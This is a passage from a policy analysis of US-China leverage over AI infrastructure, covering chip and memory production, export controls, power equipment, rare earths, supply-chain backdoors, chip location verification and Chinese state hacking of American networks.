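China's capacity to make its own AI chips is very uncertain. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that Chinese factories could produce the processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027. The number depends on how many of the chips work and how much factory capacity Huawei diverts from phones. Even the high estimate is only about equal to the 6 million Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to autumn 2025, and Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy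 as Nvidia's to do the same computing.

Memory may limit China's production of AI chips before processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. US rules ban HBM sales to China, so Huawei has been drawing on a limited stockpile. The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to mass-produce an older kind of HBM in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues think it has yet to prove it can. If CXMT fails, Huawei could have millions of working processors that it can't turn into finished AI chips.

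### The machines that make the chips

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Netherlands has not let the Dutch company ASML sell them to China since 2019. China has reportedly built a prototype, but it will not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

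Chinese factories make advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, most of them from ASML. In *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) puts the number at 343. He expected leading Chinese chipmakers to receive a first Chinese-built equivalent around the end of 2026, but did not think it was ready for production. Foreign companies still hold about three quarters of China’s overall market for chipmaking equipment.

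The United States and its allies could still slow the growth of China's chip industry by stopping sales of DUV machines. This is one aim of the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but it had not yet become law. If sales stopped, the machines China already has would keep producing chips for a time.

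### Transformers, switchgear and batteries

A data centre needs transformers to bring power down to a usable voltage, switchgear to distribute it safely and batteries to smooth demand and cover interruptions. American imports of these goods rose from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. The coalition represents domestic manufacturers, so it has an interest in making imports look alarming. Its own figures suggest that direct dependence on China is fairly modest except in batteries. By value, China supplied 10% of the imported transformers, 6% of the switchgear and 59% of the batteries, or about $17 billion of the $77 billion total. Batteries accounted for about $12 billion of that.

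China's direct share of transformer imports was 27% in 2020, and the coalition suspects that the fall since then is overstated. Chinese transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, while American transformer imports from Vietnam grew by almost the same amount. Exporters may be relabelling Chinese transformers to avoid tariffs, but Vietnam could instead be using the Chinese transformers itself and exporting its own. Even if every transformer from Vietnam were really Chinese, China's share would be only about 16%, and adding all of Thailand's would bring it to about 25%.

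A stronger reason to distrust the low figure is that the coalition counts everything under customs heading 8504, which includes power converters as small as phone chargers. For the high-power transformers that utilities buy, it cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that US imports from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. So the United States may have become more dependent on China for the equipment that is hardest to replace.

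High-power transformers took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take five years. As of April 2026, almost half of the American data centres planned for the year were likely to be late or never built, partly because of shortages of electrical equipment. Losing Chinese supply would also hurt buyers who had never bought from China, because those who had would join the same queues for equipment from Mexico and Japan.

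Suppose the country in the earlier example, which wants to grow from 100 units of compute to 300, gets a tenth of its transformers from its rival and can't replace any of them after a cutoff. It can then power 180 of its 200 new units and ends the year 7% short of its plan. If the rival supplies a quarter of its transformers, it ends up 17% short. These losses would matter, but they are much smaller than the 67% it would lose in a total embargo on chips. A government could reduce them further by putting AI data centres ahead of solar farms and housing in the queue for transformers.

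Chinese dominance is much greater in batteries. Most new grid and data centre batteries use lithium iron phosphate, and China makes 99% of the material for their positive electrodes. American factories can assemble these batteries but still need the Chinese material. South Korean companies make other kinds of lithium-ion battery, but lithium iron phosphate batteries are about 35% cheaper to manufacture and less prone to overheating. Losing the Chinese supply would probably delay new data centres and make them more expensive, without stopping many of them.

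The United States has no comparable leverage over China's electricity. Goujon and colleagues think power does not limit China's AI build-out. They expect China to have enough available power by 2030 to run data centres equivalent to 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's current systems, even after allowing for the inefficiency of Chinese chips.

### Rare earths and germanium

Rare earths are metals used in electronics mainly for strong, compact magnets. China mined 60% of the rare earths for magnets in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025, during a trade war with Washington, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced much wider controls, which would have applied to foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of certain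 rare earths from China.

Within months of the first restrictions, carmakers, robotics companies and consumer-goods makers risked having to halt production for lack of magnets, according to NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*. The shortages helped push Washington into backing down, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing then suspended the October controls.

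This is the best evidence that Chinese supply leverage works, but the pressure came mainly from industries other than AI. Magnets also go into chipmaking machines, so a long embargo would eventually reduce the supply of AI chips, but it would hurt car factories well before then. A rare-earth embargo against an AI project is therefore mostly deterrence by punishment. It might persuade a president to hold back, but it would not make the project fail.

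Germanium is more closely connected to AI because manufacturers use it in the cores of optical fibre, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack. China makes about 79% of the world's germanium, and Goujon and colleagues think a shortage could stall the construction of data centres. The world produces very little germanium, so a government could build up a useful reserve at modest cost if it could find sellers. However, the coalition points out that China's opaque licensing makes it hard for foreign buyers to stockpile its minerals.

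Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban a year later. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that ordinary licensing and a ban on sales to the American military remain in force (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

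### Spare parts

Withholding spare parts affects machines that are already running. If a chipmaking machine works for twelve months on average before it breaks down, and a repair takes a week, the machine is available about 98% of the time. If the replacement part takes six months to arrive, availability falls to two thirds. The factory loses nearly a third of the machine's output, even though the machine breaks down no more often while in use.

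The United States could threaten China's DUV machines in this way, if the Netherlands and Japan agreed. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Goujon and colleagues expect that without servicing the machines would deteriorate and eventually fail. An early version of the MATCH Act would have banned this servicing. The version that congressional leaders accepted in December instead requires American permission for it, so Washington could allow it in normal times and refuse it in a crisis.

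A shortage of parts also makes physical damage more harmful, because repairs take longer. Suppose a saboteur destroys the transformers at a one-gigawatt data centre. The owner loses a quarter of a gigawatt-year of computing if replacements arrive in three months, but eight times as much if they take two years. A state that can both damage equipment and withhold replacements can therefore do more harm than it could with either ability alone.

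China could cut off transformer supplies to the United States to some extent, but American owners have other suppliers and can improvise. Crusoe, the company building a large OpenAI site in Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power stations. The owner of a damaged Chinese chip factory would have fewer options, because replacing an advanced lithography machine would require buying from ASML or using the unproven Chinese alternative.

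### Taiwan

China's share of US imports of servers and other computers, by value, fell from 51% in 2020 to 4% in 2025, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. Taiwan's share rose from 8% to 34%. The United States still imports more than 95% of its servers, and many of those from Mexico presumably also contain chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors.

China depends on TSMC too. American rules stop it from ordering its own advanced AI chips there, but TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. If TSMC's plants stopped, neither state could get more of these chips.

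The United States would lose much more than China. TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips is more than 11 times that of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for their best ones. An American project that had planned to triple its compute would be left with little more than its existing machines, while China's domestic factories could keep producing. America would still start with far more compute, so China would need years to catch up, but the gap would stop widening.

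China would have to strike Taiwan's chip plants or blockade the island to cut off America's supply, because it can't do so by refusing an export licence. Both options are far more dangerous for China than a trade dispute, since either could start a war with the United States. A blockade would suit deterrence better because China could lift it and leave the plants intact. But China would probably also lose the Dutch and Japanese maintenance engineers on whom its own chip factories rely.

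### Which goods are harder to replace

America could replace Chinese power equipment more easily than China could replace EUV machines from America's allies, because China has no alternative supplier of those machines. Several countries make transformers and switchgear, so a buyer who loses one supplier faces delay and higher prices but can turn to another.

The claim is weaker for minerals. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to develop, which is longer than the wait for a Chinese EUV machine if the 2030 date is right. But America could protect its AI project without replacing all of its Chinese rare earths, by giving the toolmakers what they need and letting other industries bear the shortage. China can't ration EUV machines in the same way because it doesn't have any.

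A different weakness of American leverage is that much of it belongs to other countries, whereas China can withhold its minerals without anyone's agreement. Goujon and colleagues score shares of the semiconductor supply chain on a scale from 0 to 4, giving the United States 0.7, China 0.6 and America's allies together 2.5. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so a decision made in Washington could lose a Dutch company much of that revenue. CNAS (2026) reports that allies resent giving up Chinese sales while American companies remain free to sell some AI chips there.

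### Whether using leverage wears it out

Critics of export controls, including Huang, argue that the controls give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve. Some evidence supports this. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, sales by China's five largest makers of chipmaking equipment grew at an annual rate of 36%, while the Chinese sales of the five largest foreign makers shrank by 3% a year. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker that Washington blacklisted in 2022, has reportedly replaced more than half of its foreign tools with local ones.

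However, China set out to end its dependence on foreign tools long before the United States expanded its controls, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out. The controls probably made Chinese chipmakers more willing to buy local machines that were nearly good enough. They can't have had that effect where no adequate local machine existed, so the objection is stronger for etching and deposition tools, where Chinese companies are relatively advanced, than for EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, conclude that the bans have slowed China but that older equipment is helping it narrow the gap anyway.

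Chinese restrictions have encouraged Americans to find alternatives too. The Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in the rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, according to The Independent's *China's rare earth export delay offers US a chance*. Ian Lange, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, thought in October 2025 that America and its allies could significantly reduce China's dominance within a year. That looks optimistic given how long mines take to open, though recycling and recovery from existing mines could be faster.

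Deterrence also depends on whether a state has already used its leverage. A permanent ban gives the rival no reason to behave better, because nothing it does will bring the goods back. China has suspended its harshest mineral controls until January 2027, so the United States still has something to lose. Washington already withholds its best chips and high-bandwidth memory, but it could also threaten to cut off maintenance and rented compute.

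Congress may soon reduce Washington's room to bargain. Another bill attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Business Times notes that such laws would stop a president from trading the controls away. They would make the restrictions more reliable but leave Washington with less to offer Beijing in return for restraint.

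## Foreign-made equipment as a way in for sabotage

A state can also threaten equipment it has already sold. Latent access is a way into equipment, left by its maker or someone else in the supply chain, that a state can use later. It could let the state switch off running machines within hours, whereas an embargo does not stop machines that are already running.

### Four things people call a backdoor

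A backdoor is a hidden way into equipment that someone has put there on purpose. An ordinary flaw is a mistake in the equipment's design or software. Anyone who finds a flaw can use it, so it helps the maker's government only if that government learns of it first. A remote-maintenance channel is a connection the maker openly provides to diagnose faults and send updates. A maker's legal duty to obey its government may let that government use whatever access the maker already has, but the duty doesn't create any access by itself.

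A state can have latent access to equipment its companies sell abroad, without any backdoor, if the equipment has a maintenance channel and the law obliges the maker to help the state. In *Electrotech Moneyball*, a 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University, Benich, Stewart and Krejsa explain that many modern grid devices have remote control built into their firmware, the software that runs the device. The maker could use it to degrade or disable the equipment. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies to assist intelligence work, so in their view a Chinese manufacturer could not refuse an order to do this.

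Simeon Gilding, who used to run the signals intelligence and offensive cyber missions of the Australian Signals Directorate, described how his team imagined having the legal power to direct a supplier of 5G equipment (quoted in Collins and Bronk, 2025, *AI Geoeconomics*). They concluded that no one would know what they were doing and that, if anyone found out, they could plausibly deny it. This is an informed opinion about what is possible, and it doesn't show that China has done it.

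Buying from a friendly country reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. American law can also compel companies to help with some kinds of surveillance, though they can challenge the orders in court. A state doesn't always need the maker's help, either. In 2020 Russian state hackers inserted malicious code into a routine update from SolarWinds, an American software company. The update went to thousands of organisations, including US government agencies.

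### What past operations show

The longest known operation of this kind used Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. Most of the company's employees never knew. Iran grew suspicious enough to arrest a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, but according to the CIA's own history it soon resumed buying the machines.

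The Crypto AG case shows that hidden access to foreign-made equipment can last for decades. However, the machines kept working while the spies listened, so customers had no breakdown to investigate. Sabotage is harder to hide once it begins because it disrupts the equipment.

In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon, followed by walkie-talkies the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. The pagers carried a Taiwanese company's brand, which shows that a state can tamper with equipment even when neither the state nor its companies are known to make it.

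The attack also shows that a state can't hold a target at risk for long if it expects to lose its hidden access soon, because it can't wait for the right moment to strike. Several news outlets reported that Israel set off the pagers when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. The operation was also easier in one respect than sabotaging an AI project would be, because Hezbollah had to buy in secret through middlemen. An American AI developer can deal directly with manufacturers and have its own engineers inspect the equipment when it arrives.

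A third case shows why reports of tampered hardware need careful checking. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the report in detail. American and British cybersecurity agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious chips. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published more in 2021. Eight years after the first story, nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

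The Supermicro story was technically plausible and relied on many anonymous sources, and the same is true of much of the writing about AI data centres. A hardware backdoor is a physical object, so the best evidence of one would be a device that independent experts could take apart.

### The Gladstone report

The most alarming claims about American data centres come from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre executives. In November 2024 they inspected a data centre with a team of former special forces operators. The Harrises redacted many passages before publication and randomised the length of the gaps.

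Harris and Harris write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that a saboteur could use as backdoors. They add that such electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese transformers. The second claim is more important because it is about something that has happened, but it apparently rests on an article by CBN News, the news service of a Christian broadcaster.

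Harris and Harris are also worried about a small chip on each server's circuit board called a baseboard management controller. It monitors temperature and power, and keeps running when the server is off. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of these chips, and every Nvidia DGX server contains one. China would have to infiltrate ASPEED or its suppliers to use the chips for sabotage, and Harris and Harris give no evidence that it has. Any DGX servers that reach China contain the same chips, so this weakness isn't limited to the United States.

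The report's best-known claim is that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. A former special forces operator said someone could destroy a key component for under $20,000, and the data centre's security lead estimated the repair time. Elsewhere Harris and Harris put the cost at $20,000 to $30,000. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't check whether the attack would work.

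The claim is also weaker evidence for latent access than it may seem. Harris and Harris discuss the attack under physical security, and nothing in the published text suggests it needs a tampered component. The operator who priced the attack assumed the attacker already had the parts, and presumably left out the cost of getting people to and from the site. One operator also said simple, cheap additions to the building could block the cheapest versions of the attack. An owner who acted on the warning could therefore remove part of the danger fairly quickly.

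*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article for TIME, describes a real attack on one component of an American AI data centre, as recounted by the people behind the report it covers. The attack failed, but success would have put the whole site out of action for months. The article doesn't name the victim, the attacker or the component. Leaving out these details may be responsible, because publishing them could help an attacker. But much as with the Supermicro story, readers have to trust unidentified people about a weakness they can't examine for themselves.

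### Transformers and inverters

There is better evidence that American AI companies buy Chinese power equipment. Oligarch Watch's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* uses customs records to show that an affiliate of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, imported at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers, weighing 2,218 tonnes in total, for xAI's Colossus data centre in Tennessee. xAI also bought transformers from a South Korean company, and the records don't show what share of the site's power runs through the Chinese ones.

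The purchase records don't show whether anyone tampered with the equipment. A transformer is mostly iron, copper and oil, with no software of its own, although owners often attach electronic monitors and controls. In 2019 US authorities seized a Chinese transformer on its way to a substation in Colorado, which led to fears that it contained hardware for disrupting the grid. The government has kept its reasons classified, so the seizure shows that officials were worried, but not whether they found anything.

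Inverters are a more serious concern because software controls them. They convert the direct current from batteries and solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Chinese companies accounted for two thirds of the world's inverter shipments in 2024, according to Benich and colleagues.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and batteries and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents didn't mention. Such a device could let someone bypass the firewall between the equipment and the internet. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who didn't identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. No one has published evidence that the devices were intended or used for sabotage.

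Benich and colleagues think inconsistent stock-keeping is the more likely explanation. A factory might use one circuit board for several products and leave the radio on all of them. But they add that an undocumented radio is a weakness whatever the reason, because a state could exploit it in a crisis.

According to the same Reuters report, someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, and there is no public sign that the Chinese government was involved. It is still the clearest evidence that someone can use equipment's connection to its manufacturer to turn it off from another country, without a secret radio.

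### Digital controls and passive parts

Benich and colleagues argue that the risk from Chinese-made equipment is concentrated in the digital layers that control how it behaves. A grid battery, for instance, consists of chemical cells and a management system that decides when they charge and discharge. The cells have no software or network connection, but someone who took over the management system could shut the battery down and might contribute to a fire. The distinction matters because, if every Chinese part were equally dangerous, the United States would have to replace a vast amount of equipment that it can't yet make.

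They would therefore make the management system at home and keep buying cheap cells from abroad. They would also allow Chinese solar panels, because panels keep producing electricity whatever happens to trade. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, had earlier suggested that Washington might tolerate Chinese dominance in relatively "dumb" components.

Recent attacks fit this argument. In December 2025 Russian state hackers attacked more than thirty energy facilities connected to Poland's grid, targeting the remote-control devices rather than the solar panels. But these attacks only show what hackers do when they come in through networks. A state with access to the factory has other options, and a former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished installation.

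The pagers partly support the official's view, since inspectors who checked only their software would have missed the explosives. But physical tampering is hard to hide on a large scale. xAI's transformers arrived in 1,069 packages. If one package held a hidden device, inspectors who took apart 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it, but one damaged transformer would probably shut down only part of the site. If a saboteur tampered with 100 packages to threaten more of the site, the same inspection would have a better than 99% chance of opening at least one, though the inspectors would still have to recognise what they saw.

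A malicious update avoids this problem because a single file can reach every device a company has sold, and the company can wait until the crisis to write it. Inspecting the equipment on arrival would therefore find nothing. This is the best reason to accept the Carnegie Mellon argument as it applies to large-scale sabotage, though the argument may understate the danger to a single very valuable building.

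Data centre owners can protect themselves by cutting the connection to the manufacturer or by putting a trusted controller between the equipment and the outside world, but it is unclear how many do. Benich and colleagues report that only 10–20% of the American electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. They also cite an estimate that on-site and nearby generation will meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data centre demand up to 2030. Much of this equipment will be outside the federal rules, so protecting it will depend on each owner's diligence.

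### American chips in China

China makes most of its own power equipment, so the United States has few ways into it. Chinese AI developers depend on American companies mainly for chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found Chinese computing projects worth over $3.2 billion with links to restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included universities and state-owned engineering groups. The total includes plans as well as finished installations, so it doesn't show how many of the chips are running.

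On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. Nvidia had said about two weeks earlier that it would resume sales of the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it referred to calls in Congress for tracking technology in exported chips and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's chips could already be tracked and shut down remotely.

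Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. The denial is fairly credible, because Nvidia could lose customers worldwide if such a switch were discovered. Beijing's preference for domestic chips gave it another motive for the accusation. But Nvidia can only vouch for what it knows, and an intelligence agency that had found a flaw in the chips or recruited an employee would not tell the company.

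The proposals in Congress were about verifying a chip's location. In the best-known method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the proposal, says location verification would not enable government surveillance. Knowing roughly where a chip is also doesn't let anyone shut it down.

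Beijing's suspicion had some basis in the early versions of the bill. A marked-up July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* includes an apparently deleted passage about studying ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. It adds that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. This is weaker than a ban on kill switches, and Chinese officials would probably notice the difference.

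The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on 26 March and quoted a leading supporter who said it would implement location verification. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, but that version required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. By early December the bill was part of the same defence package as the MATCH Act, which was not yet law. Eastland reported that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory on exported AI chips.

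Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software monitors the health of chips and can estimate where they are, but customers install it themselves and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive everyone's location data, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the number of chips covered so far at more than 100,000. That is only about 2% of the number of Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in a single year.

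Fleet Intelligence could help Washington discover that a cloud company in Malaysia has lost some of its chips. It gives almost no access to the chips once they are in China, because a buyer of smuggled chips has no reason to install it. A Chinese developer can also keep its cluster off the internet, which would make even a real kill switch hard to trigger remotely.

The United States may also be able to tamper with equipment before it reaches foreign customers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe National Security Agency staff intercepting network equipment on its way to such customers and adding surveillance tools. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. Officials who can put a tracker in a server have physical access to that server before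 it leaves, although a tracker is far from a means of sabotage.

Chip factories may also be exposed. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. It is not publicly known whether ASML could do the same to the older machines in Chinese factories, and a decision to disable them would involve the Dutch and US governments.

### Which state has more latent access

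China probably has more access that it could use at short notice than the United States does. Chinese manufacturers have ordinary maintenance channels into batteries and inverters in the United States, Chinese law requires them to cooperate with the state, and the incident of November 2024 showed that someone in China can turn such equipment off. The United States would need a hidden way into Nvidia's chips to sabotage a Chinese AI cluster in a comparable way, and no one has shown that one exists. It would also need a way to reach the chips, which may not be connected to an outside network.

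If American access existed, it would be more valuable than China's, because disabling the chips would stop the computing directly and Chinese developers would struggle to replace them. A data centre that loses its batteries may be able to keep running on grid power, and American owners can buy inverters elsewhere. China therefore has more ways in, but it may not be able to do more harm to an AI project.

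This judgement is only somewhat more likely than not to be right. The United States and its allies carried out the best-documented supply-chain operations, which suggests that American agencies are good at them and may have undiscovered access. Chinese agencies may have hidden access too. Searches have failed to find it, but that is weak evidence against it because so few people have taken the equipment apart. American access through chips is likely to shrink if Beijing succeeds in moving Chinese developers to Huawei chips, while China's access will grow if American data centres keep installing Chinese batteries without replacing the controls.

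## How deeply each state has penetrated the other's infrastructure

States can also break into equipment that they did not help make. Chinese state hackers have been inside American phone companies, power utilities and water systems, and leaked documents show that American spies broke into one of China's most important technology companies. Many of these intruders only wanted information, and there is little public evidence that any of them got near an AI project. The state with more intrusions therefore could not necessarily sabotage its rival's AI project more easily.

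### Spying and preparing to sabotage

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a rival's infrastructure in peacetime to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. Espionage, which takes information, can use the same methods, so investigators often have to infer an intruder's purpose from the target. For example, a water utility has few secrets worth stealing, so a foreign military that spends years in its network probably wants something other than information.

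A state that has broken into a utility's network can't necessarily disrupt its service. A utility has office computers for email and billing, and separate control systems, known as operational technology, that open valves and switch circuits. To turn off the water, an intruder in the office network would still have to reach the control systems, learn how that particular plant works and get round its safety mechanisms. Even then, the operators might restore service by hand within hours.

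Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two Chinese state hacking groups. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) criticises American policymakers for treating them as one threat. Salt Typhoon is a spying operation, which was useful to China as soon as the hackers had the data. Volt Typhoon has given China access that is mainly useful later, in a crisis or a war.

### Salt Typhoon

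Salt Typhoon targeted nine American telecom companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and stole call recordings and a large set of call records, according to US officials cited in Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The hackers reportedly got into Donald Trump's and JD Vance's mobile phones. They may also have reached the systems phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The intrusions probably began around 2022, and American investigators discovered them in 2024.

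The full list of victims is much longer, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts it at hundreds of companies. T-Mobile suffered relatively little harm because its staff had spent months looking for suspicious activity. When they found a compromised system in a data centre near Seattle, the company's head of cybersecurity and three colleagues went there and cut the system's cable.

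Few victims can be sure that hackers have left their networks. Nikita Shah writes in CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* that, two years on, Washington still can't confidently say it has removed Salt Typhoon from US phone networks. In August 2026, a House of Representatives investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One company's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, but that doesn't prove the company took part in the hacking.

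The Salt Typhoon hacks of phone networks could help China find out how far American AI developers have got, because officials and executives discuss AI on the phone. But the hacks are poor evidence that China could stop an AI project. Although the hackers may have had enough control over some phone networks to disrupt them, most of the data in a training run moves between chips inside a data centre.

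### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a hacking group called Volt Typhoon. Since mid-2021, the group had been breaking into infrastructure organisations on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*).

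US agencies were more confident by February 2024. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and several allies, they assessed with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The advisory, which its Australian co-author also published (ASD's ACSC, 2024), is the source of the figure of at least five years for the hackers' access. That figure applies only to the office networks of some victims.

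The agencies thought the hackers meant to move from there into operational technology. In one confirmed case, they said, the hackers had reached a control system and could have reached another. So in at least one place China had probably gone beyond access and come closer to causing disruption, but the agencies did not report the same for most victims.

The electricity and water utility in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, is one of the few victims to have spoken publicly about being hacked. Volt Typhoon was in its network for more than 300 days in 2023, according to Dragos, the security company that helped remove the hackers. The utility learned of the intrusion when the FBI called. The hackers took information about how the utility operated its equipment and how its grid was laid out, which would be useful for planning sabotage.

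In July 2025 Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference that Volt Typhoon had wanted to stay hidden in American networks for a very long time and had "really failed", according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. Companies had learned what to look for from the February 2024 advisory, and some had found the hackers and asked for help.

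That now looks too optimistic. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research arm, revealed that Volt Typhoon had spent about three years using a second hidden network, which the researchers call Silent Train. Its hacked routers and other devices disguise where the hackers are connecting from. Volt Typhoon began building Silent Train before the FBI dismantled the old network in December 2023, and expanded it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). The hackers used it to break into software that companies use to manage whole networks, so a single intrusion could give them control over many machines.

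Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, and that many were in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen thinks the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned against treating the findings as a complete record of Volt Typhoon's activity. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Energy Department facilities and several utilities have also been affected.

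Walter may still have been right about the footholds investigators had found by 2025, but the group itself survived. In autumn 2026 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said hackers linked to Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure, including operational technology (ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*). If he was describing confirmed intrusions, China has penetrated further than the 2024 advisory suggested for most victims.

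### What intruders have managed to disrupt

China is not publicly known to have used this access to cause damage. Russia had broken into American energy, nuclear and water organisations by 2018, but Lonergan and Poznansky point out that it does not appear to have used that access either, even after it invaded Ukraine and Washington armed the Ukrainians. Russia may have been holding back, or the access may have been less useful than it looked.

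Iran has been less restrained. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Adam Segal and Matt Ferren, 2026) describes a series of attacks by Iranian-backed hackers that summer. At least 12 American states reported attacks on water utilities' controllers, and some operators lost control of their systems and then water pressure. A newspaper also reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power station for four days.

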